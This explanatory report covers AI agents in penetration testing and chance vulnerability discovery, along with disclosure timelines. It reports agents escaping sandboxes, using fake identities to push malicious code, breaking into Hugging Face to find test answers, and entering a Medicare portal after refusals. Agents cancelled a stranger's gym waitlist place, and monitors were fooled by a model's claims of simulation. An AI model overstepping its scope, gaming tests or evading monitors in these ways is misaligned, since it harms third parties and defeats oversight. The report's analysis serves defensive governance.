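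| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The first column counts acts such as deceiving a person, faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would produce, because Anthropic used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behavior. The models that committed these acts also reasoned, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Even so, stating the scope plainly did not stop Mythos 5 in most runs. The two columns rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but committed a severely harmful act in a third of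 the hacking runs. A firm that has checked a model against one kind of limit should therefore not assume that the model will respect another.

Anthropic's July view is therefore probably right for Opus 4.7 but doubtful for Mythos 5. A written scope is worth having, but an operator should not rely on it alone.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents left their scope in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own exercises. AISI's *Incident Report* covers the runs, which used seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In those 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people.

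Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The remaining five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their combined runs.

Most of the 19 actions were part of a single attempt by one agent to get malicious code into an unrelated open-source project. The agent proposed the code, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The 10 runs were therefore not fully independent, so it is risky to treat 10 in 122 as a general rate.

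AISI's instructions also had gaps. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI said it had not "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also prohibited the intended solution, so an agent that obeyed every rule had little chance of succeeding. A badly written exclusion can therefore lead an agent to go out of scope. But AISI notes that in some runs an agent misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

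AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis in October. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the model kept attacking the project after being told that its targets were real. In Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, however, telling the model unambiguously that the target was on the public internet had always stopped it from publishing its package by the original route. An operator therefore can't count on a plain correction working every time.

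Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody has asked them to hack anything. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) cites studies, including research by Qu and colleagues, that found coding agents doing insecure or harmless but out-of-scope things during ordinary work. It also describes a team of three developers who had turned off the requirement that a person approve each command an agent runs. Two of the agents deleted tables from live company databases. Nothing was lost, because both tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, but none of the controls could have distinguished a temporary table from a vital one.

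None of these studies gives a matching figure for human testers. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin et al., 2025) offers the closest comparison. It tested ten professionals and several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, finding nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. Testers were scored on what they found, so the study is better evidence of an agent's skill than of its restraint.

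### Limits the agent cannot argue with

Anthropic has since written rules for outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They come close to being rules of engagement for agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks the firms to do the following:

1. Run the test in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and check the seal before every evaluation.
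2. Have the model try to escape from the environment beforehand, under close human supervision.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution.
4. State the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits in every prompt.
5. Run a separate monitor that knows the scope, alerts a person to any violation and ends the run.

The prompt should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and the model has to reconcile it with what it observes. Mythos 5 did so by concluding that the internet was fake.

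The monitor should not depend on the agent's own account of its actions. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the record of the PyPI incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to treat them as harmless. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped in the research model's case, where the monitor probably would have missed the break-in if the model had not described the harm in its reasoning. An operator would do best to check the actions alone and the reasoning separately.

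General safety filters are not a good substitute for rules of engagement, because they have no information about what the owner has agreed to. The hacking filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three July incidents. But they would have been triggered near the start, by text showing that the exercise involved an attack, so they would also block an approved penetration test. A second filter, designed to detect dangerous actions by coding agents, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's run looked so much like a normal exercise.

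An agent also needs a way to give up. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used the command in every replay, within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, and each time the command failed. A working command to give up might have prevented both break-ins.

### A clinic's rules, written twice

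Salomon and colleagues distinguish what an agent has permission to do (its mandate) from everything it can bring about with its tools, passwords and network connections (its effective authority). Instructions only describe the mandate, so the operator has to build limits outside the model to narrow the effective authority.

The clinic from the earlier example, here called Northgate Clinic, could do both. An AI agent is to test its booking website, which runs on two rented servers. The testing firm sends all of the agent's traffic through a gateway, a separate computer whose settings the agent can't change. Each rule below appears both as an instruction to the agent and as a check that still works if the agent ignores the instruction.

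| Part | Sentence in the instructions | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Test only the booking site and its two servers. | The gateway passes traffic only to the listed addresses. |
| Exclusions | Do not test the payment processor or any other supplier. | A firewall limits which outside systems the clinic's servers can contact. |
| Methods | Do not flood the site or contact staff. | The gateway allows five requests a second and blocks email. |
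| Found passwords | Report any password you find, and do not use it. | The gateway holds every login that does not use one of the firm's test accounts. |
| Hours | Test only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. | The gateway closes at 5 a.m. |
| Data handling | Do not open real patients' records. | A filter withholds any page with a patient number that is not on a list of invented patients, and pauses the run. |
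| Contacts | Report problems to the duty engineer. | An alert phones the engineer and the clinic's IT manager, and the run ends if neither answers within 15 minutes. |
| Stop conditions | Stop if the site slows down or you cannot complete the task. | A monitor times the site's responses and cuts the connection if they slow down. The firm tests the exit command beforehand. |
| Signed authority | The clinic has approved this test. | The agent will not start without a scope file signed by whoever can consent for each system. |

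Four events during the test show how far the checks go.

An old page on the booking site contains a mistyped link to a look-alike domain, which belongs to another Northgate Clinic, a veterinary practice in a different city. The agent follows the link. The sentence about targets leaves room for the mistake that Opus 4.7 made, since the name is right and the site was reachable from the target. The gateway blocks the request because the address is not on the list, and nobody has to be woken up. The engineer has to get involved only if the agent reports that the blocked site appears to belong to the clinic. The engineer would then find out who owns the site and, if the clinic does, get its approval before adding the address. The agent should never be able to edit the list.

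**A supplier's server.** The agent finds a flaw that lets it send requests through one of the clinic's servers, which can reach the payment processor. Only permitted traffic between the agent and the booking site passes through the gateway. Anthropic's research model reached the internet in a similar way, through the machines it was supposed to attack. The firewall on the clinic's servers would block requests to most outside systems, but it has to allow requests to the processor so that patients can pay, and it can't easily distinguish a patient's payment from the agent's probe.

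The agent should therefore stop once it has shown that the server will send a request to a harmless address that the firm controls. A human has to decide whether to go further, and the clinic can't make that decision alone, because the processor would have to consent. The firm could avoid the problem by testing a copy of the booking site that connects to the processor's practice system.

The agent may find a file containing a database password. A criminal would try it, and the clinic may well want to know how far a criminal would get. When the agent tries to log in with the password, the gateway holds the attempt and alerts the engineer. The clinic can approve the login if the password opens the booking database on one of the two servers, but not if it opens an account at the laboratory that processes the clinic's blood tests. The file may not make clear which it is, so the engineer has to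 ask the IT manager. Once the agent controls one of the clinic's servers, it can try the password from there without sending a recognizable login through the gateway, so the firm would need a second check on the server itself.

**Patient records.** The agent changes an invented patient's appointment number, and the site returns a real patient's details. The filter detects the patient number, withholds the page and pauses the run. It has to do this before the page reaches the model, because many agents run on a model in an AI developer's data center, and the real patient's details would be sent there.

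The withheld page is enough to prove the flaw. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard likewise advises testers to prove they have access to health records without opening them, for example by recording a file's permissions. People still have to decide whether the agent may count how many records are exposed, and whether the clinic must inform the patient or a regulator. The filter can also miss private records that a human tester would recognize immediately, such as a scanned biopsy letter with no patient number. Testing on a copy of the site filled with invented patients would be safer than relying on the filter.

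The last three events all need a person who understands the clinic's systems, but under the rules the test runs while that person is asleep. More approval steps could make things worse. Salomon and colleagues warn that badly placed approvals lead to fatigue, and an engineer who has to approve forty logins a night will soon stop reading the requests. The clinic could let the agent test a copy of the site during office hours, with the IT manager at his desk, and keep the night sessions for the few checks that need the live system.

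## Flaws an agent finds by chance

A chance discovery is one that an agent makes while doing a task that did not call for testing the system in question. The errand agent made one when it opened a stranger's invoice. The clinic has rules of engagement because somebody planned a test, but nobody writes them for booking a gym class or looking up a statistic. An agent that comes across a vulnerability during such a task therefore has no list of targets, no gateway and no duty engineer to call.

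### From noticing to reporting

A chance discovery has up to five steps, and a person could stop after any of them.

| Step | On the supplier's website | What disclosure norms ask of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A download fails, and the agent sees that the invoice's web address ends in a plain number | Tell the owner if it looks serious |
| Confirming | The agent tries the next number and receives another customer's invoice | Take the least that proves the flaw, from your own accounts if possible, and stop |
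| Using | The agent fetches invoices by number because the site's menu no longer offers them | Don't, however useful it would be |
| Continuing after a refusal | The site answers "access denied", and the agent looks for another way in | Stop at the first clear refusal |
| Reporting | The agent tells someone what it found and did | Tell the owner promptly and in private, admit what you accessed, and keep no copies |

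A person does nothing wrong by noticing a flaw. A customer who sees a number in a web address, for example, has only read her own screen. Owners disagree about whether the finder may then test the flaw. Some invite a minimal test, while others, such as Services Australia, forbid any. An older version of Services Australia's policy added that the agency could test a reported problem itself. A careful finder who does test avoids other people's data. She can open a second account of her own and try to reach its invoices from the first. If she succeeds, she has proved the flaw using only her own data.

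Using the flaw to finish a task is more serious, because the finder gains from it and can no longer call it research. It is worse still if the system has refused access, because someone who reads "access denied" and looks for a way around it cannot later claim she thought the site was open to her. Reporting the flaw doesn't undo any of this, but it lets the owner fix it and check whether anyone else has exploited it.

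A person usually has time to think between steps, but an agent can go through the first four in seconds, and its operator may see only the finished task.

### A place on a gym waitlist

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on an agent that had gone through most of these steps after its user, Andrew Bird, asked it to book a popular gym class. Fox News identifies Bird as head of AI at the software company Affinda. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's accounts and apps. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, according to Willison (2026).

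The agent noticed that the booking software did not enforce its limit on how far ahead members could book. It then used the flaw to reserve classes beyond that limit, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had canceled the first person's place on the waitlist, so Bird was now third.

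The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains why this worked. The software checked who was asking when someone made a booking or joined a waitlist, but not when someone canceled. Bird told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. The software didn't let one member add another to a list, so the stranger would have to rejoin at the back.

The cancellation, which the agent described as a test, was a poor choice of test. A person checking for the same flaw could have canceled the booking of a friend who had agreed to it. The agent canceled a stranger's booking without first finding out whether the cancellation could be reversed. This also moved Bird up the list, so the agent exploited the flaw while confirming it.

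Commentators disagree about whether Bird had asked for this. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that he had, because he asked for first place when the software had no legitimate way to give it to him. The Next Web objects that, by the ABC's account, the first cancellation came before Bird asked for anything. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and Fox News both put the first cancellation after his request. Fox News stresses that he asked whether moving up was possible and never told the agent to remove anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate also concluded that he had not explicitly approved the action.

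If the cancellation came first, the agent was trying out the software's weaknesses on a real person with no request to justify it. If it came second, Bird supplied the goal and the agent chose the means. Roth's argument has some force in that case, because Bird already knew that his agent had got past one of the gym's limits. But Bird had asked a question, and the agent could have answered it without harming anyone. A human assistant would have told him that the only way to move up was to remove the people ahead of him, then waited for his reply. In *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier recalls that he had been using this kind of story as a hypothetical in talks about AI "genies", which grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

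The evidence comes almost entirely from Bird and his chat messages. Information Age reports that many people are skeptical of his account, since his employer sells AI products. The booking company would not discuss specific security matters with the ABC. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the newest models from leading developers will usually refuse to do this sort of thing.

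Bird then asked the agent to write to the booking company about the flaw. It drafted an email and sent it after he approved. Disclosure norms require little more than that. Pausing for approval before the cancellation, too, would have prevented the harm. However, nobody appears to have told the person who lost the place. A vulnerability report goes to whoever can fix the flaw, and the sender may not think of the people already affected.

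### A search for Medicare statistics

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It had trouble finding the figures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which Services Australia runs. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the model would not take no for an answer.

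It is less clear how much of the agent's activity at the Medicare portal was a break-in. OpenAI later said that the agent had run commands on the server, retrieved internal files and credentials, and written files. But the news site The Record, whose findings Bot Mutiny summarizes, examined archived copies of the portal and found that it had allowed guest access since March 2025. The site's code sent requests for statistics to an address that needed no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was still unclear whether this was a hack.

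Both accounts could be partly right. Requesting statistics as a guest is ordinary use of a public website, but making the server run commands and reveal its own program files is not. The Record published its analysis before OpenAI mentioned commands and credentials, and neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs. OpenAI did tell Services Australia that the agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back. The person who found the Satchel flaw proved it in much the same way, but on her own computer.

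The dates below come from Bot Mutiny, Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), and documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age sets out in order.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal (June 18 in the United States) |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia's public tip-off inbox at 2:42 a.m. |
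| September 11 | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
| September 14 | They start checking whether the flaw is real |
| September 15 | They confirm it, and the agency informs the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| September 22 | The agency contacts OpenAI for details for the first time |
| September 24 | Albanese makes the incident public |

The public learned of the break-in 97 days after it happened. Nobody at OpenAI had recorded it for up to the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling the agency. The government had the email for the last 14 days.

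The agent does not seem to have alerted anyone. OpenAI found the incident by reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and Services Australia hadn't noticed anything. Ax Sharma of the firm Manifold Security told Coker that if one of the best-resourced AI companies can't see its own agent probing someone else's system, other organizations should assume they can't either, unless they monitor what their agents do.

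### Vulnerability report or breach notice

Albanese objected to both the delay and the way OpenAI had told his government, and part of the dispute was over what kind of message the email should have been. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had notified the organizations and was helping them address potential vulnerabilities (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

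| | Vulnerability report | Breach notice | OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main point | The system has a flaw | Someone has been inside the system | A "security vulnerability" that a model had used |
| Contents | Affected product, steps to repeat, likely impact | When it happened, what the intruder read, copied or changed, and whether access continues | The method, and what the model had read and written |
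| Timing | After the sender has checked that the flaw is real | As soon as the sender knows, even with gaps | At least 29 days after OpenAI's internal record |
| Address | The owner's disclosure inbox | The people who handle attacks, by phone if necessary | The disclosure inbox |
| First response | Reproduce the flaw | Save the logs, change passwords, look for other damage | Wait for the daily sweep, then reproduce the flaw |

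The email was both a vulnerability report and a breach notice. It contained much of what a breach notice needs, but OpenAI sent it on the timeline of a vulnerability report and to the address for one. Services Australia uses that inbox for potential flaws, and on its website it tells people to report cyberattacks through a form run by the Australian Signals Directorate. By those rules, OpenAI was right to send the flaw to the inbox but should have reported the intrusion through the form.

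Whether the agency responded quickly also depends on whether the message was a vulnerability report or notice of a break-in. The agency promises finders a reply within 21 business days if it confirms the problem, and it confirmed this one in three, which is quick for a vulnerability report. But the message sat unread for almost 36 hours, which is a long time if it was reporting a break-in. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and several other government bodies heard nothing for nine days.

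OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but later said publicly that the model had retrieved some. The mistake doesn't change how an engineer repairs the flaw, but it matters a great deal to someone handling a breach, who has to decide whether to change the credentials that day.

OpenAI may have been following its usual practice. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its AI tools find in other people's software and flaws that turn up when it uses outside systems. Staff validate each finding and generally follow the recipient's own reporting procedure. These rules are sensible for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, but the policy has no separate procedure for one that OpenAI's own model has already exploited. The company later said that it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation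 was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The law may not have required OpenAI to move faster. Breach-notification laws usually place the duty on the organization that holds the data, not on the intruder, and most cover only personal information. OpenAI says its agent did not access individual records. Services Australia has met a related problem before. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency acknowledged in plans from 2022 that it had no legal power to make other organizations share information about a breach affecting credentials it had issued.

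OpenAI also had to decide which incidents to report. Its agents had visited the websites of three other Australian bodies. It told the Victorian health department on September 10 and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on September 18. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare heard only on September 24. OpenAI said that the activity there did not meet its disclosure thresholds because the agents seemed to have obtained only public data, and that attempts to bypass the institute's access controls had failed. Those attempts revealed no flaw for the institute to fix, but most owners would want to know that someone had tried to get in, and a threshold based on what an agent obtained excludes all failed attempts.

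Services Australia would have benefited more from a short breach notice in August, sent to its security chief and the Australian Signals Directorate, than from the complete email it got in September. OpenAI could have sent the vulnerability report later, once it had checked the details.

### Two companies to tell about Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models were taking hacking tests inside a sealed environment. They got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and delivering software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI then had flaws to report to JFrog and a breach to report to Hugging Face. Unlike the gym agent, these agents had instructions to exploit software, but neither Artifactory nor Hugging Face was their assigned target, and they came across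 the flaws in both while stuck on something else.

OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, after the agents' heavy use had knocked Artifactory offline. By July 8 it had rebuilt the service and told JFrog, Artifactory's maker, about a flaw that had given the agents administrator access, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The report was prompt and correct, but OpenAI had missed most of the incident. Those in charge of the response did not yet understand that agents had also been reaching the internet and leaving one another messages, and the agents were soon doing both again by other routes.

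Hugging Face found the intrusion before hearing from OpenAI. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The National (2026). OpenAI realized it was involved on July 20. It told Hugging Face and announced its involvement on July 21. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI that they were concerned by its apparent failure to detect and disrupt the activity in real time.

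OpenAI thus took about a day to tell Hugging Face and at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. It was less able to delay in the first case because Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident publicly. OpenAI also learned of the two incidents in different ways. It said in a statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had handled the Hugging Face incident with "a traditional security incident response playbook". It had historically treated misalignment largely as a matter for research publications, and it found the Medicare break-in during a review of misaligned activity. An owner should not have to wait longer for a breach notice because of which team found the breach.

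Other incidents involve neither a vulnerability nor an obvious victim. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode publicly, but then promised a framework for reporting such behavior. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a similar gap in European rules. The EU's categories of reportable incident don't clearly cover a wiki full of agents' posts, and reports go to the authorities rather than the public.

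### Whom an agent should tell

In the Hugging Face case, one agent judged the attack "arguably unauthorized" but carried on, according to an excerpt of its reasoning that OpenAI published. Others considered the break-in unethical and refused to take part. OpenAI's account does not mention any agent alerting a person, so those refusals did little to protect Hugging Face from the agents that continued. An agent that finds a flaw by chance should therefore do more than stop. It could tell its user, its operator or the system's owner.

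The user is the person who typed the request. Telling the user does the least harm if the agent is wrong, because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. It also keeps the user's affairs private. But the user may be asleep, may not understand the message, or may be pleased with the result. When Bird learned that his agent had got past the booking limit, he asked whether it could also get him up a waitlist. A user who wants to help may not know whom to contact. The bookkeeper at the furniture shop might write to the supplier's general address, get no answer and forget about it.

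In a business, the operator is usually the company rather than the employee at the keyboard. An agent could alert whoever looks after security there, such as a shop's IT contractor, who can weed out false alarms before they reach an outsider. OpenAI's disclosure policy requires a security engineer to review every report on a flaw that an automated system has found. An operator can also take the report elsewhere if an owner doesn't respond. The same policy lets OpenAI go to national cybersecurity bodies, and publish if it cannot reach the owner. Confidentiality is a smaller problem here, though an employee who used the office agent to book a medical appointment might not want the IT contractor to read about it.

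The drawback is that the operator may do nothing. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and the company now says it should have responded faster to some early signals. An operator may also keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland, in Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* (2026), praised OpenAI for going public about Hugging Face but argued that such disclosure should not remain voluntary. In the same collection, David Parry of Murdoch University warned against punishing people who report. Both are right. If an agent's duty ends with telling its operator, the operator needs a duty to tell the owner and some assurance that a prompt report will count in its favor.

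An agent that contacts the owner itself avoids this problem. Services Australia could have heard about its portal in June. But the agent would have had to decide on its own whether it had found a flaw or intended guest access, and experts were still arguing about that in September. Owners would also receive every agent's mistaken reports, with nobody checking them first.

Direct contact is also the worst option for confidentiality. Suppose a company is secretly planning to buy the supplier and has an agent collect information about it. If the agent emailed the supplier about the invoice page, the supplier would learn who was looking and perhaps why. The email would also identify the agent's user as a possible intruder before he had heard about the problem or spoken to a lawyer.

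An agent that gets no reply from a system's owner might try a similar-looking address and send details of the flaw to the wrong company, or post them on a public page where attackers could read them. If agents routinely report flaws, criminals could exploit this by putting a notice on a web page that asks visiting agents to report security problems to a certain address with the relevant files attached.

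Developers' published rules mostly favor stopping and asking. OpenAI says it is training its agents to request clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and to stay within their original permissions even after they discover exposed credentials. It has also connected its monitoring of models' reasoning to alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These alerts inform the operator even if the agent reports nothing. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, was more explicit about contacting outsiders. It told Claude to raise concerns, ask for authorization or decline, and for now to basically rule out reporting people's misconduct to outside parties without permission,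 because Claude's judgment was not yet good enough. The passage is about wrongdoing by the people Claude works for rather than flaws in software, but the same doubt about judgment applies to an agent deciding whether to email a stranger about a security hole.

For now, the agent should stop, tell both the user and the operator's security contact, and draft a report for a person to send. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends human review of agents' actions in general, particularly where an agent deals with outside services or other users. The agent's message should describe the flaw separately from what the agent did. In the invoice case, the agent could state that changing a number in the address opened one invoice belonging to another customer, give the time, and confirm that it tried no other numbers. With those facts, the operator can send a breach notice immediately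 and a vulnerability report after checking.

An exception makes sense for agents that run unattended and may alter something that belongs to someone else. Their operator could approve a short emergency message and the address to send it to in advance, and a person could send the technical details later. The gym's staff might well have been able to put the stranger back in first place that evening if anyone had told them.

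## How long a flaw can be kept secret

Once a report has reached someone who can fix the flaw, the finder and the recipient have to decide how long to hide it from everyone else. Under an embargo, they withhold it only from the public, and only while someone is working on a fix. No disclosure norm supports leaving the owner uninformed, as OpenAI's delay over the Medicare portal did.

### The bargain behind 90 days

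When the person who found the flaw in Satchel writes to the maintainer, they make a bargain. She keeps quiet so that he can write a fix before attackers learn of the flaw, and he accepts that she will publish on a set date even if he hasn't finished. The owners of the applications that use Satchel carry most of the risk and have no say in the bargain.

A long embargo makes sense if people need weeks to write and test a fix and nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. If an attacker finds it in the second week, keeping it secret after that mainly helps the attacker, because the owners of the affected applications don't know they need to defend against it.

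The usual limit of 90 days is a compromise, and not everyone uses it. CERT/CC, a US center that passes reports between finders and vendors, has long published flaws after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, did the most to establish the 90-day limit after it started in 2014. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* describes the 90 days as time for vendors to develop a patch privately. In 2021 the team added 30 days for businesses to install the patch.

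Project Zero had hoped that vendors would ship fixes well before day 90, to leave users time to install them, but it saw no significant change in how quickly vendors developed patches. The team thought that moving straight to 60 days plus 30 would probably be too abrupt, according to *Google project zero 30 day grace period security bugs*.

### Anthropic's new deadlines

Five years later, Anthropic decided on a much larger cut. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, argues that the old norms assumed that flaws were fixed at human speed and were unlikely to be rediscovered, and that "neither assumption holds today".

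| What starts the clock | What Anthropic does at the end | Current policy | From January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reports a high or critical flaw | Publishes the flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| It reports any other flaw | Publishes the flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| The maintainer doesn't answer the first report | Aims to bring in an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| A patch becomes available | Publishes full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
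| Attackers are exploiting the flaw | Publishes the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

The new deadlines apply only to reports that Anthropic sends on or after January 1. A maintainer who hears about a critical flaw on December 31 has until March 31, while one who hears a day later has until January 31.

Anthropic has not always enforced its old 90-day deadline. It still hasn't published some high and critical flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago, and it is now giving the maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, observes that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Maintainers have little reason to hurry if missing a deadline has no consequences, so the overdue reports will be an early test of whether Anthropic will enforce the new one.

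A flaw can stay secret longer if it is in software that is hard to deploy, such as software for critical infrastructure. The same applies to a flaw in a specification, such as the definition of an internet protocol, because every product that follows the specification may have to change. In these cases, Anthropic will agree on a timeline with the vendor. Its announcement doesn't define "hard to deploy", so some vendors will probably argue about what qualifies.

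The new deadlines also exclude AI-discovered findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. Zorz notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those findings. There is good reason not to start a 30-day countdown on them. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first scan of curl, a widely used data transfer tool. The scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities, and the project accepted five, all of low severity. Threatening to publish all 45 would have pressured the maintainers over dozens of ordinary bugs.

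But the exclusion fits badly with Anthropic's reason for the change, because another model can find a flaw just as easily whether or not a person at Anthropic has reviewed the report. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thinks other people would probably have found and reported the same problems if Anthropic hadn't. An unreviewed report of a truly critical flaw could therefore be urgent but have no stated publication date.

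### Project Zero and OpenAI

Project Zero still gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, plus 30 days for users to install the patch if the vendor meets the deadline. On July 29, 2025, the team also began publishing, within a week of reporting a flaw, who received the report, which product is affected, the filing date and the deadline (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

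The early notice is for companies that build products from other companies' parts. Willis (2025), announcing the trial for Project Zero, explained that a flaw is fixed for users only when they install the update, not when one vendor sends a patch to another. A phone maker that sees a notice about its chip supplier can at least ask when the patch is coming.

*Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public list of these notices, includes flaws that the team reported to Apple on October 30, 2026, with deadlines on January 28, 2027. If Project Zero and Anthropic both report the same critical flaw to a vendor on January 4, Project Zero's deadline is April 4 and Anthropic's is February 3. The flaw will be public in February even if Project Zero would have waited until April. As more finders discover the same flaws, the finder with the shortest deadline will increasingly set the publication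 date for all of them.

OpenAI's 2025 policy does not commit to "strict publication timelines", and the company usually publishes only after the vendor or maintainer agrees. It may publish without agreement if there is credible evidence of active exploitation, if the recipient has not acted diligently, or if publication is essential to protect the public interest, among other grounds. This gives a slow maintainer more time, but it also removes a fixed deadline that would push a negligent vendor to act.

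In October 2026, OpenAI proposed a plan for critical flaws in software that many products depend on. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organizations that need time to protect others, such as hosting providers, get a head start.
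3. Responders bring in governments.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors and operators.
5. After the patch ships, responders publish guidance and help people install it.

Maintainers make the final decision on who hears about a flaw early. They would weigh an organization's protective role, how long it needs and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. The plan does not set a length for the early-notice window, and OpenAI asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long it should be and how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak.

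The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know about the flaw. If each of 100 organizations had a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking, independent of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Telling too many organizations can therefore make a leak likely even if each one is careful.

### Two months of secrecy about PHP

OpenAI based its plan on two critical flaws in PHP, including the one that Calif and Wiz found separately. The flaws let attackers run their own code on websites, and by some estimates more than 70% of sites use PHP. OpenAI says it prepared for two months with PHP's maintainers and other companies before the fixes came out on October 21, 2026.

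The preparation gave companies such as Cloudflare time to build protections before anyone published the flaws. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, considers the process in some ways a model of cooperation, but reports that it broke down "at the moment of truth". Companies rushed to install the patches, and many sites had already gone offline as a precaution.

Secrecy had already partly failed by then. Wiz had found both flaws. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) cites an Amazon Web Services report of attempts to exploit the flaws before they were public, though it is uncertain whether any attempt worked on a real system. The attempts don't show whether the attackers found the flaws themselves or learned of them from a leak, and Syed and Khan also caution against assuming that the attackers used AI.

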